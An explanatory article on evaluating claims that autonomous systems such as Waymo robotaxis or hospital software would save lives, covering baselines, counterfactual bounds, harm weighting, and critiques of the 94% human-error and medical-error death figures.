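# Checking claims that autonomous systems would have saved lives

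## What a lives-saved claim says

A lives-saved claim is a claim that replacing people with an autonomous system in some task would have reduced deaths, or will reduce them. Robotaxi companies make such claims about human drivers. Developers of hospital software make them about patients whose decline the staff noticed too late, and some defence officials make them about civilians who die in strikes that humans plan. People usually make these claims to argue for deploying a system sooner or more widely. The claims are hard to check because half of the comparison never happened. Either the machine was absent when the people died, or no human was driving when the machine drove safely.

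Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, runs driverless cars in several American cities and made a typical claim on 19 March. Waymo (2026) wrote that its analysis suggested the system was "preventing approximately one serious-injury crash every 8 days" while driving over 4 million miles a week. This figure can be reproduced from Waymo's public data through December 2025, which showed 35 fewer serious-injury crashes over about 170.7 million miles, or one fewer for every 4.9 million miles. A fleet that drives slightly more than 4 million miles a week covers that distance in about eight days.

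A lives-saved claim compares a count of what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the system, so nobody can name the people who were saved. Waymo's safety data page, for example, reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death over 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its published rates imply that its cars had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers on the same miles would have had about 58. The 3 crashes have police reports, but the 58 is an estimate made by applying the crash rate of local human drivers to Waymo's mileage. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, told the traffic columnist Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, that the company knows exactly when and where its own cars drove, but "for humans, it's not as easy".

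The answer therefore depends mostly on the estimate of 58 for human drivers. A standard 95% interval around Waymo's count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance variation in that count could move the answer from 55 to somewhere between 49 and 57. If the estimate for human drivers is off by a fifth, the answer moves by nearly 12.

Results from a single city are weaker evidence. When Waymo (2026) repeated the eight-days figure on 24 June, it gave the example of Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes in 5.4 million miles and Waymo's cars had none. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as the typical driver would also have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. The June post worded the main claim a little more carefully than the March one, as "an estimated one fewer" crash every eight days, which is better because the figure is the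 expected number of crashes minus the observed number.

### Three forms of the claim

People put lives-saved claims in three forms, and each needs different evidence.

One form of the claim is that a system would have prevented particular past deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. Waymo reported that the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A hospital could do something similar by running an alarm program over the records of patients who died. These claims concern real deaths of identifiable people, but the system's behavior is hypothetical.

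Another form of the claim is that the system does less harm than people do for the same amount of activity. The eight-days claim is one example. Another is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, put Waymo's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. A military version would compare civilian deaths per strike. In this form, the machine's conduct is on record, and what people would have done is imagined.

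The last form of the claim is that a certain number of people die for every month the system is delayed. Waymo makes this argument by citing a model from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in which deploying cars only marginally better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Multiplying the rate of prevented crashes by the length of a delay gives a claim of this kind. If the fleet prevents one serious crash every eight days, taking it off the road for thirty days would lead to nearly four more. Both sides of the comparison are then forecasts, and any error in the rate carries over to the estimated harm from waiting.

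These forms often appear together, and one may be used to make up for a weakness in another. In answer to a question about deaths on its data page, Waymo explains that it does not report them as a separate category because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It then cites the Chandler simulations. Mentioning them is fair, but they are evidence about what the cars might have done, and the question is about the cars' actual record.

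### The basic terms in one example

In a hypothetical city, people drive 10 billion miles a year and have 100 fatal crashes, or 1 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet there drives 1 billion miles in the same year and has 5 fatal crashes, or 0.5 per 100 million miles.

The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm can occur. In a hospital it would be patients monitored, and in war, strikes carried out. The human record is the baseline, the performance with which one compares the system. Relative risk is the system's rate of harm divided by the baseline's rate, here 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. The counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different; in this case, had people driven the fleet's billion miles. At the baseline rate they would have had 10 fatal crashes, so the fleet gets credit for preventing 5. In general:

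crashes prevented = exposure × (baseline rate − system's rate)

Now suppose that the fleet drives only in daylight. People in the city drive 8 billion of their miles in daylight, with 40 fatal crashes, and 2 billion at night, with 60. Their daytime rate is 0.5 fatal crashes for every 100 million miles, the same as the fleet's. Against that baseline, the relative risk is 1 and the estimate of prevented crashes falls from 5 to zero, even though the crash data are the same. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases examined differ systematically from the cases the claim is about.

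Waymo adjusts its human baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If robotaxis do more than the usual share of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, the baseline crash rate is too low and the comparison understates how safe robotaxis are relative to human drivers.

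A raw count means little without exposure, which here is the number of miles driven. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* sets roughly 60 Waymo crashes bad enough to injure someone or set off an airbag against more than 50 million miles of driving. Counts that favour Waymo need the same context. Between the company's June and September updates, its total of prevented injury crashes rose from 707 to 841 because its cars had driven about 50 million more miles. The reduction relative to human drivers was 82% in both updates.

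Relative risk can also mislead, because the same change can look larger as a multiple than as a percentage. CleanTechnica's *Waymo* (2026) converted the March figure of 92% fewer serious crashes into a rate 13 times lower, which is correct arithmetic (1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5). By September the reduction was 95%, or about 20 times lower. The move from 13 to 20 looks much larger than the move from 92% to 95%, but both describe a drop from 8 to 5 serious crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers. The latest figure is based on only about 3 crashes, and one more would lower the multiple from roughly 19 to 14 or 15.

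### The links every claim needs

A lives-saved claim takes five steps to get from a record of harm to a number of lives. A weak step limits the whole claim, however good the others are.

1. A pool of deaths that the system could have prevented. About 100 people die on American roads every day, and it is tempting to start from all of them. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas and leaves out freeways, so it supports a claim about a much smaller pool.

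2. A comparison, which fixes the counterfactual. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers, because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. A sober driver who is watching the road would be a harder standard, and would give a smaller number.

3. A step from the outcome that someone measured to deaths. The eight-days claim is about crashes in which police recorded at least one person as incapacitated or killed. Anyone who hears it as a claim about lives has supplied this step unaided.

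4. An assumption about exposure: how much activity there would have been without the system, and who would have carried it out.

5. An account of added harm, meaning harm that occurs under the system and would not have occurred under people.

The fourth link is easy to overlook. In its subtraction, Waymo assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove. This is reasonable for riders who would have called an ordinary taxi, but wrong for those who would have taken the bus or stayed at home. It is also doubtful for the miles a robotaxi drives empty between passengers, since someone driving a private car would not have driven them. Waymo replies that its service would have to raise total driving by over 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic.

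For trips that replace human driving, Waymo's threshold is too low. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human baseline of 3.77, so the fleet breaks even if it drives 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaces. A trip that replaces no human driving prevents no crash by a human driver and adds a small risk of its own, however little the total mileage grows. The number of prevented crashes therefore depends on the mix of trips, which cannot be determined from crash data.

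Claims about rates account for added harm better than replays of past deaths do. Waymo's count includes its own crashes, whoever was at fault, so the 55 is a net figure for the crashes counted. To match how police record human crashes, Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. The count also misses problems that involve no collision. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, draw on their years of safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything, and Turnbull mentions Atlanta passengers stranded when a Waymo drove into floodwater. None of this looks large enough to cancel a gap between 3 and 58, but anyone claiming a net effect has to address it.

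### How a claim grows in retelling

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's September 2026 announcement that its cars had been in "841 fewer injury-causing crashes" than human drivers would have been. It also quotes Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, which described the figure as "how many injuries it has prevented". The link to Electrek's article is worded more bluntly, stating that Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries.

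Other outlets also switched from crashes to people, or went further. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, has 841 injuries in the headline but 841 injury crashes in the summary. On the French site Developpez.com, the summary of *Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents* says that more than 800 people escaped injury. It also says the 841 avoided crashes were in situations where human drivers would have made a mistake. That addition changes the claim more than the switch from crashes to people does, because it presents a difference between two rates as a count of specific incidents, each involving a human mistake. No list of such incidents exists. The closest evidence is a few near-miss videos that Waymo released with the data, and even in those the human crash is a guess. Carscoops' *Waymo Says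 Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) says that many human drivers "probably would have hit" a cyclist who ran a red light.

"841 injuries" may be too low, because one crash can injure several people. The federal reports that Waymo relies on record only the worst injury in each crash, so Waymo cannot work out how many people its figure represents.

News coverage had also confused injury-causing crashes with injuries before this announcement. Waymo (2023) reported an 85% reduction in the rate of injury-causing crashes over its first 7 million driverless miles, and 9to5Google's *Waymo finds that its driverless cars ‘significantly outperformed’ humans* gave the result as "an estimated 17 fewer injuries". Waymo has at times encouraged this confusion. In its June post, Waymo wrote that its percentages describe a rate, "but what they add up to is people", and then counted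 crashes.

Smaller changes of wording can also alter the comparison. Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as "traveling identical routes", but the baseline is everyone who drives in the same areas. Yarin and Anand credit Waymo with over 90% fewer collisions, but that figure fits serious-injury crashes, not collisions in general. Carscoops suggested that the cars are probably even safer than the data show, because about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo had already raised the human baseline for the 841 figure to account for unreported crashes, so a reader who follows this suggestion corrects for them twice.

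## Why past deaths show only half of the effect

A claim about past deaths begins with people who died while humans were in control. It leaves out anyone whom a machine would have killed and a human would not, because under human control those people lived. To see who is missing, take everyone who uses a city's roads in a given year and compare two versions of that year, one with people driving and one with a machine. Everyone falls into one of four groups:

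- Dies either way: the person dies whoever is driving.
- Saved by the machine: the person dies under human control and lives under the machine.
- Killed by the machine: the person lives under human control and dies under the machine.
- Safe either way: the person lives in both versions, as nearly everyone does.

Statisticians sort patients in the same way. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) call the groups never survivors, responders, harmed and always survivors. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces an older set of names, which includes "doomed" and "immune", to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

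Nobody can observe which group a person is in, since each person lives through only one version of the year. Still, anyone who died under human control would either have died under the machine too or have been saved by it, and replaying the fatal crash is a way to try to tell which. The people the machine would have killed are among the millions who got home safely. In a hospital, they would be among the discharged patients, such as someone who recovered without a risky treatment that an alarm would have prompted.

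### The arithmetic of added deaths

Let h be the number of deaths under human control, p the share of them that the machine would avoid, and n the number of added deaths. The machine prevents ph deaths and adds n, so

net saving = ph − n

Suppose people drive 10 billion miles with one death per 100 million miles, or 100 deaths in total. Suppose also that an autonomous system driving the same miles would avoid 90 of these deaths but add 85 others.

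| | Lives under the machine | Dies under the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies under human control | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lives under human control | everyone else | 85 | |
| Total deaths under the machine | | 95 | |

The developer could truthfully report that the machine avoids 90% of the deaths in the human record. Replacing every driver would save 5 people.

No study of past human crashes, however large, could reveal the 85 added deaths. To find them, someone would have to run the machine through ordinary, uneventful driving, on the road or in a very good simulator, where one would occur every 118 million miles on average. Even the full 10 billion miles would not be enough to show whether this machine is safer than people, because a count of 95 deaths has a 95% interval of about 77 to 116, and the human total of 100 is well inside it.

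A replay study can at best set an upper limit on the net number of lives saved. If p is 90% and there are 100 deaths on record, the machine saves at most 90 people, and only if it adds no deaths. The study can't set a lower limit. If the machine added 120 deaths, it would kill 30 more people than human drivers did, even though it would avoid 90% of the deaths on record.

### The probability of necessity

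A replay estimates what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called the probability of necessity. This is the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. If the cause is human control and the event is a death, this probability is p, the share of past deaths that the machine would have avoided.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely data can pin this probability down. Write a for the deaths that would occur under the machine on the same miles. These are the deaths it fails to avoid plus the deaths it adds, so a = (1 − p)h + n. Rearranging gives

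p = (h − a)/h + n/h

Since n cannot be negative, p is at least (h − a)/h, the net relative reduction in deaths. Since n cannot exceed a, p can be as high as 1. Tian and Pearl's general formula reduces to these limits when all past exposure was human and deaths are rare. They showed that tighter limits require further assumptions.

For the hypothetical machine, the net reduction is 5%, so p could be anything from 5% to 100%. Waymo's cars had 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. If both figures are right, the cars avoided between 95% and 100% of the human crashes and added at most 3 new ones. A large net reduction therefore means that p must be high, but the net reduction can be small or even negative when p is high.

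Epidemiologists know this gap well. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the net fraction as the probability that an exposure caused a given case. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much the two can differ. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who go without, so the net fraction is 12.5%. Outside the trial, where half the patients choose the drug, 2 per 1,000 users die, compared with 28 per 1,000 non-users. The non-users' deaths alone come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, the same number that would die if nobody took the drug. Every user who died would therefore have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Tian and Pearl could reach an exact answer because some patients had chosen the drug and others had not. When all past driving was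 human, that kind of evidence does not exist, so the range stays wide.

The bounds also rest on assumptions:

- The figure for a must describe the same people on the same miles, so selection effects and changes in exposure can spoil it.
- The system and its surroundings must stay as they were. Tian and Pearl make this a condition of using the bounds for policy, and a software update can break it.
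- Each person must have a definite fate under each kind of control. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) places this at the centre of a 25-year dispute between Pearl, who holds that unobserved details can always turn a probabilistic account into a deterministic one, and the statistician Philip Dawid, who denies it.

If we also assume that the machine never kills anyone who would have survived with a human driver, then n is zero and p equals the net reduction. Anyone who presents a replay result as a number of lives saved is making this assumption.

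### Whether a death caused should count for more

A machine that saves 5 people and kills nobody saves the same net number of people as the machine that saves 90 and kills 85. Many people would prefer the first one. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) tried to express that preference mathematically in *Counterfactual harm*. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80 of every 100 patients survive, but the first treatment saves 30 people and kills none, while the second saves 40 and kills 10.

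A replay would rank these treatments wrongly. Among the 50 patients who would have died untreated, the lethal treatment saves 40 and the harmless one 30, so a researcher who had only the records of past deaths would recommend the lethal one.

Richens and colleagues define harm and benefit for each patient by comparison with a default action, here no treatment, and prove that the net effect is expected benefit minus expected harm. They then let the decision-maker give harm extra weight. In the driving example, where the machine saves 90 people and kills 85, a small extra weight reverses the conclusion. The machine is worse than human drivers if an added death counts for more than about 1.06 prevented deaths.

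Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the proposal's general approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that choosing whatever gives the best chance of recovery produces the most recoveries, so any rule that chooses differently must produce fewer. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, likewise conclude that more people will generally die under such a rule. They add that nobody could check the policy against its results, because nobody can see who belongs to which group.

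Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, object to counting deaths caused more heavily than deaths prevented. In their example, a player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching 42 players to the safer gun saves 6 and kills 5 on average. Under a rule that counts each death caused as two, everyone should therefore keep the more dangerous gun. The example also shows how a replay of past deaths can overstate the benefit of switching. The old gun kills 7 of the 42 players and the new one would have spared 6 of them, or 86%, yet the risk of dying falls by only a seventh.

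Gelman and Mikhaeil accept the extra weight in some cases. They compare the guns with two snakebite antidotes. The old one fails in the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the one-seventh who have a different condition. The odds are the same as with the guns, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people who would have been safe with the old one. In driving, if a machine's added deaths fell on road users at random, replacing human drivers would be like taking the safer gun, since everyone's risk would drop. A machine that was poor at detecting wheelchair users would be closer to the new antidote, and those users would have a fair complaint even if total deaths fell.

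In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) argue that the weighting is coherent. They apply the roulette numbers to a bail hearing, where cash bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse that trade, because the state would be inflicting the harm. They also respond to *Counterfactual Harm*, in which Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a case where three tuberculosis treatments rank in a circle when compared in pairs. Koch and colleagues prove that the circle disappears if the decision-maker ranks complete sets of outcomes, including those that did not happen. A circle also needs at least three options, so it cannot arise in a two-way choice between a human driver and a machine.

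A harm-weighted score can be coherent and still be impossible to calculate from data. Koch and Imai prove that even an ideal trial provides enough data only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. With two options, every such score ranks them the same way as some score based on actual outcomes alone. A special penalty for deaths caused, as opposed to deaths not prevented, therefore depends on a number that cannot be estimated from the data.

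The bounds can sometimes show that the benefit outweighs the harm even when people disagree about how to weigh added crashes against prevented ones. Waymo's cars added at most 3 serious-injury crashes, so an added crash would have to count more than 19 times as much as a prevented one to cancel the benefit. The disagreement matters much more for a machine that is only slightly better than people, which is the kind of machine the argument against delay supports deploying.

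### Added harm on the road, and the opposite error

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. If a human driver would have avoided the pedestrian, this was an added death. Otherwise, it belongs with the deaths that happen either way. Earlier crash records could not have helped anyone foresee it, because the victim was still alive when they were made.

The other event involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, recounts that on 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise car. A person driving the Cruise car would probably have stopped, but the car rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. The pedestrian survived, so the added harm was injury. Because it came after the first impact, a replay that ended there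 would have missed it.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that in about 95% of cases where a self-driving car crashes or its system disengages, the situation is routine for humans. His figure is a rough estimate and includes disengagements that hurt nobody. If it is roughly right, self-driving cars tend to fail in situations where people rarely do, so crashes by human drivers are a poor guide to where the deaths added by self-driving cars will occur.

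Judging a system by its failures alone is just as misleading. In the worked example, 95 people die under the machine. Investigators who examined those deaths would find that a human driver would have avoided 85 of them, or 89%, but they would not see the 90 people the machine saved. If they examined the 100 deaths under human control instead, they would find that the machine would have avoided 90% of them. Both findings are correct, and each makes the driver whose deaths were examined look much worse than the other, though the two death tolls differ by only 5.

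The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, but caution that such events may not be typical of driverless cars. Incident reports alone can also mislead about how the cars crash. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but someone who saw only the many rear-end crashes in the reports might think the cars brake unexpectedly.

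## Counting every death blamed on human error

The simplest way to estimate how many lives autonomous systems would have saved is to count every death blamed on human error and assume that a machine would have prevented it. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, as Zipper notes, and according to a famous statistic, 94% of crashes are due to human error. Multiplying the two gives about 37,600 lives a year. Developers have come close to making this argument. In a book excerpt on the rhetoric of driverless cars, Dan Albert quotes a Forbes profile of Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, that explained his motives by citing some 33,000 highway deaths a year, "90% of the time because of human error".

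This calculation sets p at 94% and n at zero in the formula net saving = ph − n, but neither number is based on observations of a machine driving.

### Where the 94 percent came from

The figure comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Its investigators went to the scenes of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles between July 2005 and December 2007. The statistician Santokh Singh summarised the results in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). He weighted 5,470 crashes to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

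For each crash, the investigators normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. It was often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not identify it in the rest. Singh warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault.

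The warning matters because a person was driving every one of these cars, so the last thing to happen before a crash is usually something a human did, as Vice pointed out. Zipper gave a hypothetical example in a 2021 Atlantic article excerpted in Hot Air's *The deadly myth that human error causes most car crashes* (2021). A driver in fog keeps going at 40 mph because the only sign lowering the limit to 25 is partly hidden, and hits a pedestrian at an intersection with no stoplight. The critical reason is the driver's error, although a visible sign or a stoplight might have saved the pedestrian too.

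The 2% for vehicles may also be too low. The investigators inspected the vehicles from the outside, so they could see a bald tyre but would miss most internal faults. A Maine resident nonetheless attached the NHTSA summary to testimony questioning the value of vehicle safety inspections. The resident argued that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%.

NHTSA ignored its own warning. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, the agency's page on automated vehicles based their potential to save lives on "one critical and tragic fact: 94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that an NHTSA official, Jack Danielson, told Congress much the same in July 2017. In Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation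 Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is quoted calling the agency's use of the figure "dangerous". Safety groups saw the figure as an excuse for rising crashes. NHTSA quietly took it down within days of Homendy's remarks, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

Even if the 94% figure were correct, it would be a share of crashes, and most crashes kill nobody. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) explains that the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. That leaves out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when many drunk drivers are on the road, so fatal crashes probably involve a different mix of errors.

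### Which errors a machine would avoid

Driver error is too broad a category to show what a machine would do better. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used the same survey of more than 5,000 crashes. They sorted every driver-related factor that contributed to each crash into five types, whereas the 94% figure uses a single critical reason per crash. They then imagined that every vehicle drove itself and would always detect hazards in time and never be impaired by alcohol or sleep, but would otherwise make the same choices as people.

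| Type of error | Examples | Share of all crashes | Avoided in the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other type | distraction, poor visibility, seeing a hazard too late | 23% | yes |
| Incapacitation | alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% | yes |
| Planning and deciding | speeding, illegal manoeuvres, tailgating | 41% | no |
| Execution and performance | wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% | no |
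| Predicting | misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | 17% | no |

The first two rows add up to 33%, so about two-thirds of crashes could remain. (The last three rows add up to more than that because one crash can involve several types of error.) IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that preventing even the 33% requires sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. To prevent the others, designers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for example by making cars slow down more than people do near pedestrians or in poor visibility. The IIHS pointed to the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Better perception would have dealt with only the first of that car's three problems: it struggled to identify her, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to take the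 right evasive action.

The one-third figure applies to cars that speed and tailgate as people do. Few companies would set out to build such cars, so the figure is not a forecast. Jessica Cicchino said in Transport Topics' *Study* that cars programmed to obey every traffic law would prevent more crashes. If designers could also eliminate every crash involving a planning or deciding error, the share of crashes prevented would rise from 33% to 74%.

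Waymo already appears to have exceeded the one-third reduction, since the IIHS's later comparison put its overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 68% describes a fleet sharing the road with human drivers in a few cities, while the one-third figure assumes a country with no human drivers. But the gap suggests that Waymo's cars are not just making the same decisions as human drivers with better perception.

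### A quarter of a million deaths from medical error

Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, made the well-known estimate that errors in hospitals kill 251,454 Americans a year, which would make medical error the country's third leading cause of death. An influential 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine had put the toll at 44,000 to 98,000.

Makary and Daniel took four earlier studies and worked out, for each, the percentage of hospital admissions that ended in a death from a preventable adverse event, meaning an avoidable injury from medical care. The percentages were 0.38, 0.62, 0.71 and 1.13. They averaged these and applied the result to all American admissions in 2013:

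35,416,020 × 0.71% = 251,454

The lowest of the four studies would, on its own, have given an estimate of about 135,000 deaths, and the highest about 400,000. One of the four was a report by the ratings company HealthGrades on 37 million Medicare patients. The other three together reviewed 3,974 admissions and found 35 deaths, as The Conversation pointed out soon after the estimate appeared. Makary and Daniel counted only some of the deaths in two of those reviews as preventable, which leaves about 23 of the 35.

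These reviews have a more serious problem than small numbers. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, object that the reviews set out to count injuries from care and had no method for deciding whether an injury caused the patient's death. In their example, a patient in intensive care with organ failure from sepsis gets a rash from an antibiotic that the staff should have known to avoid. If the organ failure kills the patient a week after the staff change the antibiotic, the record contains both a preventable error and a death, but the error probably did not cause the death.

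The extrapolation had other problems. One of the reviews covered only Medicare patients, who are mostly 65 or older, yet the estimate applies its death rate to everyone in hospital, including the roughly one in ten admitted for a birth. The total would also mean that error accounts for about a third of the roughly 700,000 deaths in American hospitals each year. When researchers have taken a set of deaths and asked doctors which were avoidable, the doctors have usually identified between 1% and 3%. The largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite found 3.6%, which would be about 25,000 deaths a year, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure.

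Makary and Daniel conceded that the extrapolation might limit the accuracy of their figure. They still thought it too low, because it leaves out patients treated outside hospital and errors that nobody wrote down.

### What reviewers mean by "preventable"

Starting from deaths is the better method, but it depends on whether doctors can tell which deaths were preventable. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001). They had 14 internal medicine specialists read the records of 111 patients who died at seven American veterans' hospitals. The sample left out patients admitted only for comfort care and those with advanced cancer.

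In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and gave the exact wording of the question, "Was patient death preventable by better quality of care?" Reviewers answered on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". Reviewers also estimated the percentage chance that optimal care would have prevented the death. Of 383 ratings, 2 were "definitely yes", 31 "probably yes", 65 "uncertain" and 285 "probably not" or "definitely not".

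The reviewers often disagreed about the same patient. Only 23% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistency between one review and the next. At that level of agreement, a dependable verdict on a single death would require averaging about 12 independent reviews, but 49 of the 111 deaths were reviewed only once.

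The estimate of preventable deaths fell as the criteria became stricter. According to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001), reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. The figure fell to 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer counted only patients who would have left hospital alive and lived for three months in good health, and corrected statistically for differences between reviewers. Newspapers used this figure to report a new national toll of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

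Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the Institute of Medicine report, attacked the study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He pointed out that 6% of 111 is seven patients, all from an unrepresentative group of elderly veterans. Statisticians he consulted thought that Hayward and Hofer's way of averaging the ratings had lowered the result. He also noted that 6% was close to the 8% in one of the studies behind his own report. Finally, he argued that it was indefensible to treat an error as less important because the patient was dying anyway.

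The statistical objection is reasonable. Half a percent of 111 deaths is about half a patient, so the 0.5% figure can only be an average of guesses about probabilities. The figure also combines a stricter question with a correction for disagreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the patients' prognosis. The ethical objection is fair as a point about care, and Hayward agreed that nobody should use the study to dismiss errors. But a claim to have saved a life depends on how long the patient would have lived, and most people who hear such a claim will not picture someone dying of the same illness a few weeks later.

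Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that outright blunders were a minority, and that many of the "errors" were differences of opinion about very sick patients and "not what most would call errors at all".

Disagreement among reviewers also inflates the count when preventable deaths are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 deaths were preventable. If reviewers miss 10 of those and wrongly flag 29 of the other 970 (3%), they will report 49 preventable deaths, 63% too many, despite judging about 96% of the cases correctly. In simulations based on published studies, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that a majority vote among three reviewers can overstate the number of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%.

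### Hindsight and shared causes

Reviewers know the outcome of each case, and Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite evidence that doctors judge the same care more harshly when the outcome was bad. They argue strongly against turning preventability ratings into a "casualty count". Reviewers can also be too lenient. Leape suspected that by 2001 many doctors resented the high estimates and wanted to find fewer errors.

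Crash investigators have the same problem, because they already know that the car left the road when they record that its driver was going too fast for the conditions. Other drivers may have taken the same bend at the same speed without crashing, and nobody recorded an error for them. An autonomous system has to act without knowing the outcome, so it must either slow down for every such bend or identify the dangerous ones in advance.

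Blaming a death on one error also assumes that removing the error would have prevented the death. Mueller describes a crash from the survey in which a 1993 Toyota Camry, travelling near the 40 mph limit, slid on standing water on a downhill bend and hit a utility pole, seriously injuring the driver. The rear tyres had no tread left. Investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed speed and the wet road as associated factors. New tyres, a slower driver or better drainage might each have prevented the crash, so a tyre company, a robotaxi company and a road engineer could all count it as one they could have prevented.

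In other cases, removing the error would change nothing. In one analysis that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, hospital patients who caught the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* already had an 8.0% risk of dying, compared with 1.8% for those who did not. Some of the infected patients would have died anyway. HealthGrades multiplies the number of such complications by an assumed death rate, so it can easily count these patients as victims of error.

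### Error counts as upper limits

Defenders of these figures usually say they show how much harm there is to work on. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, calls the claim that people cause 90% of crashes "a fine place to start" a discussion of automated driving, but not to end one, because automation moves some of the error from drivers to designers. Kavanagh and colleagues, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017), put preventable hospital deaths at about 200,000 a year and argue that hospitals should have to produce better data. They add that even 25,000 a year would mean about five per American hospital.

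The number of deaths blamed on human error is a good reason to work on safety, and a narrow category of error can give a useful rough limit on how many crashes a system could prevent. In the NHTSA survey, sleep and similar failures were the critical reason in about 145,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, so a device that only kept drivers awake would be unlikely to prevent much more than 7% of them.

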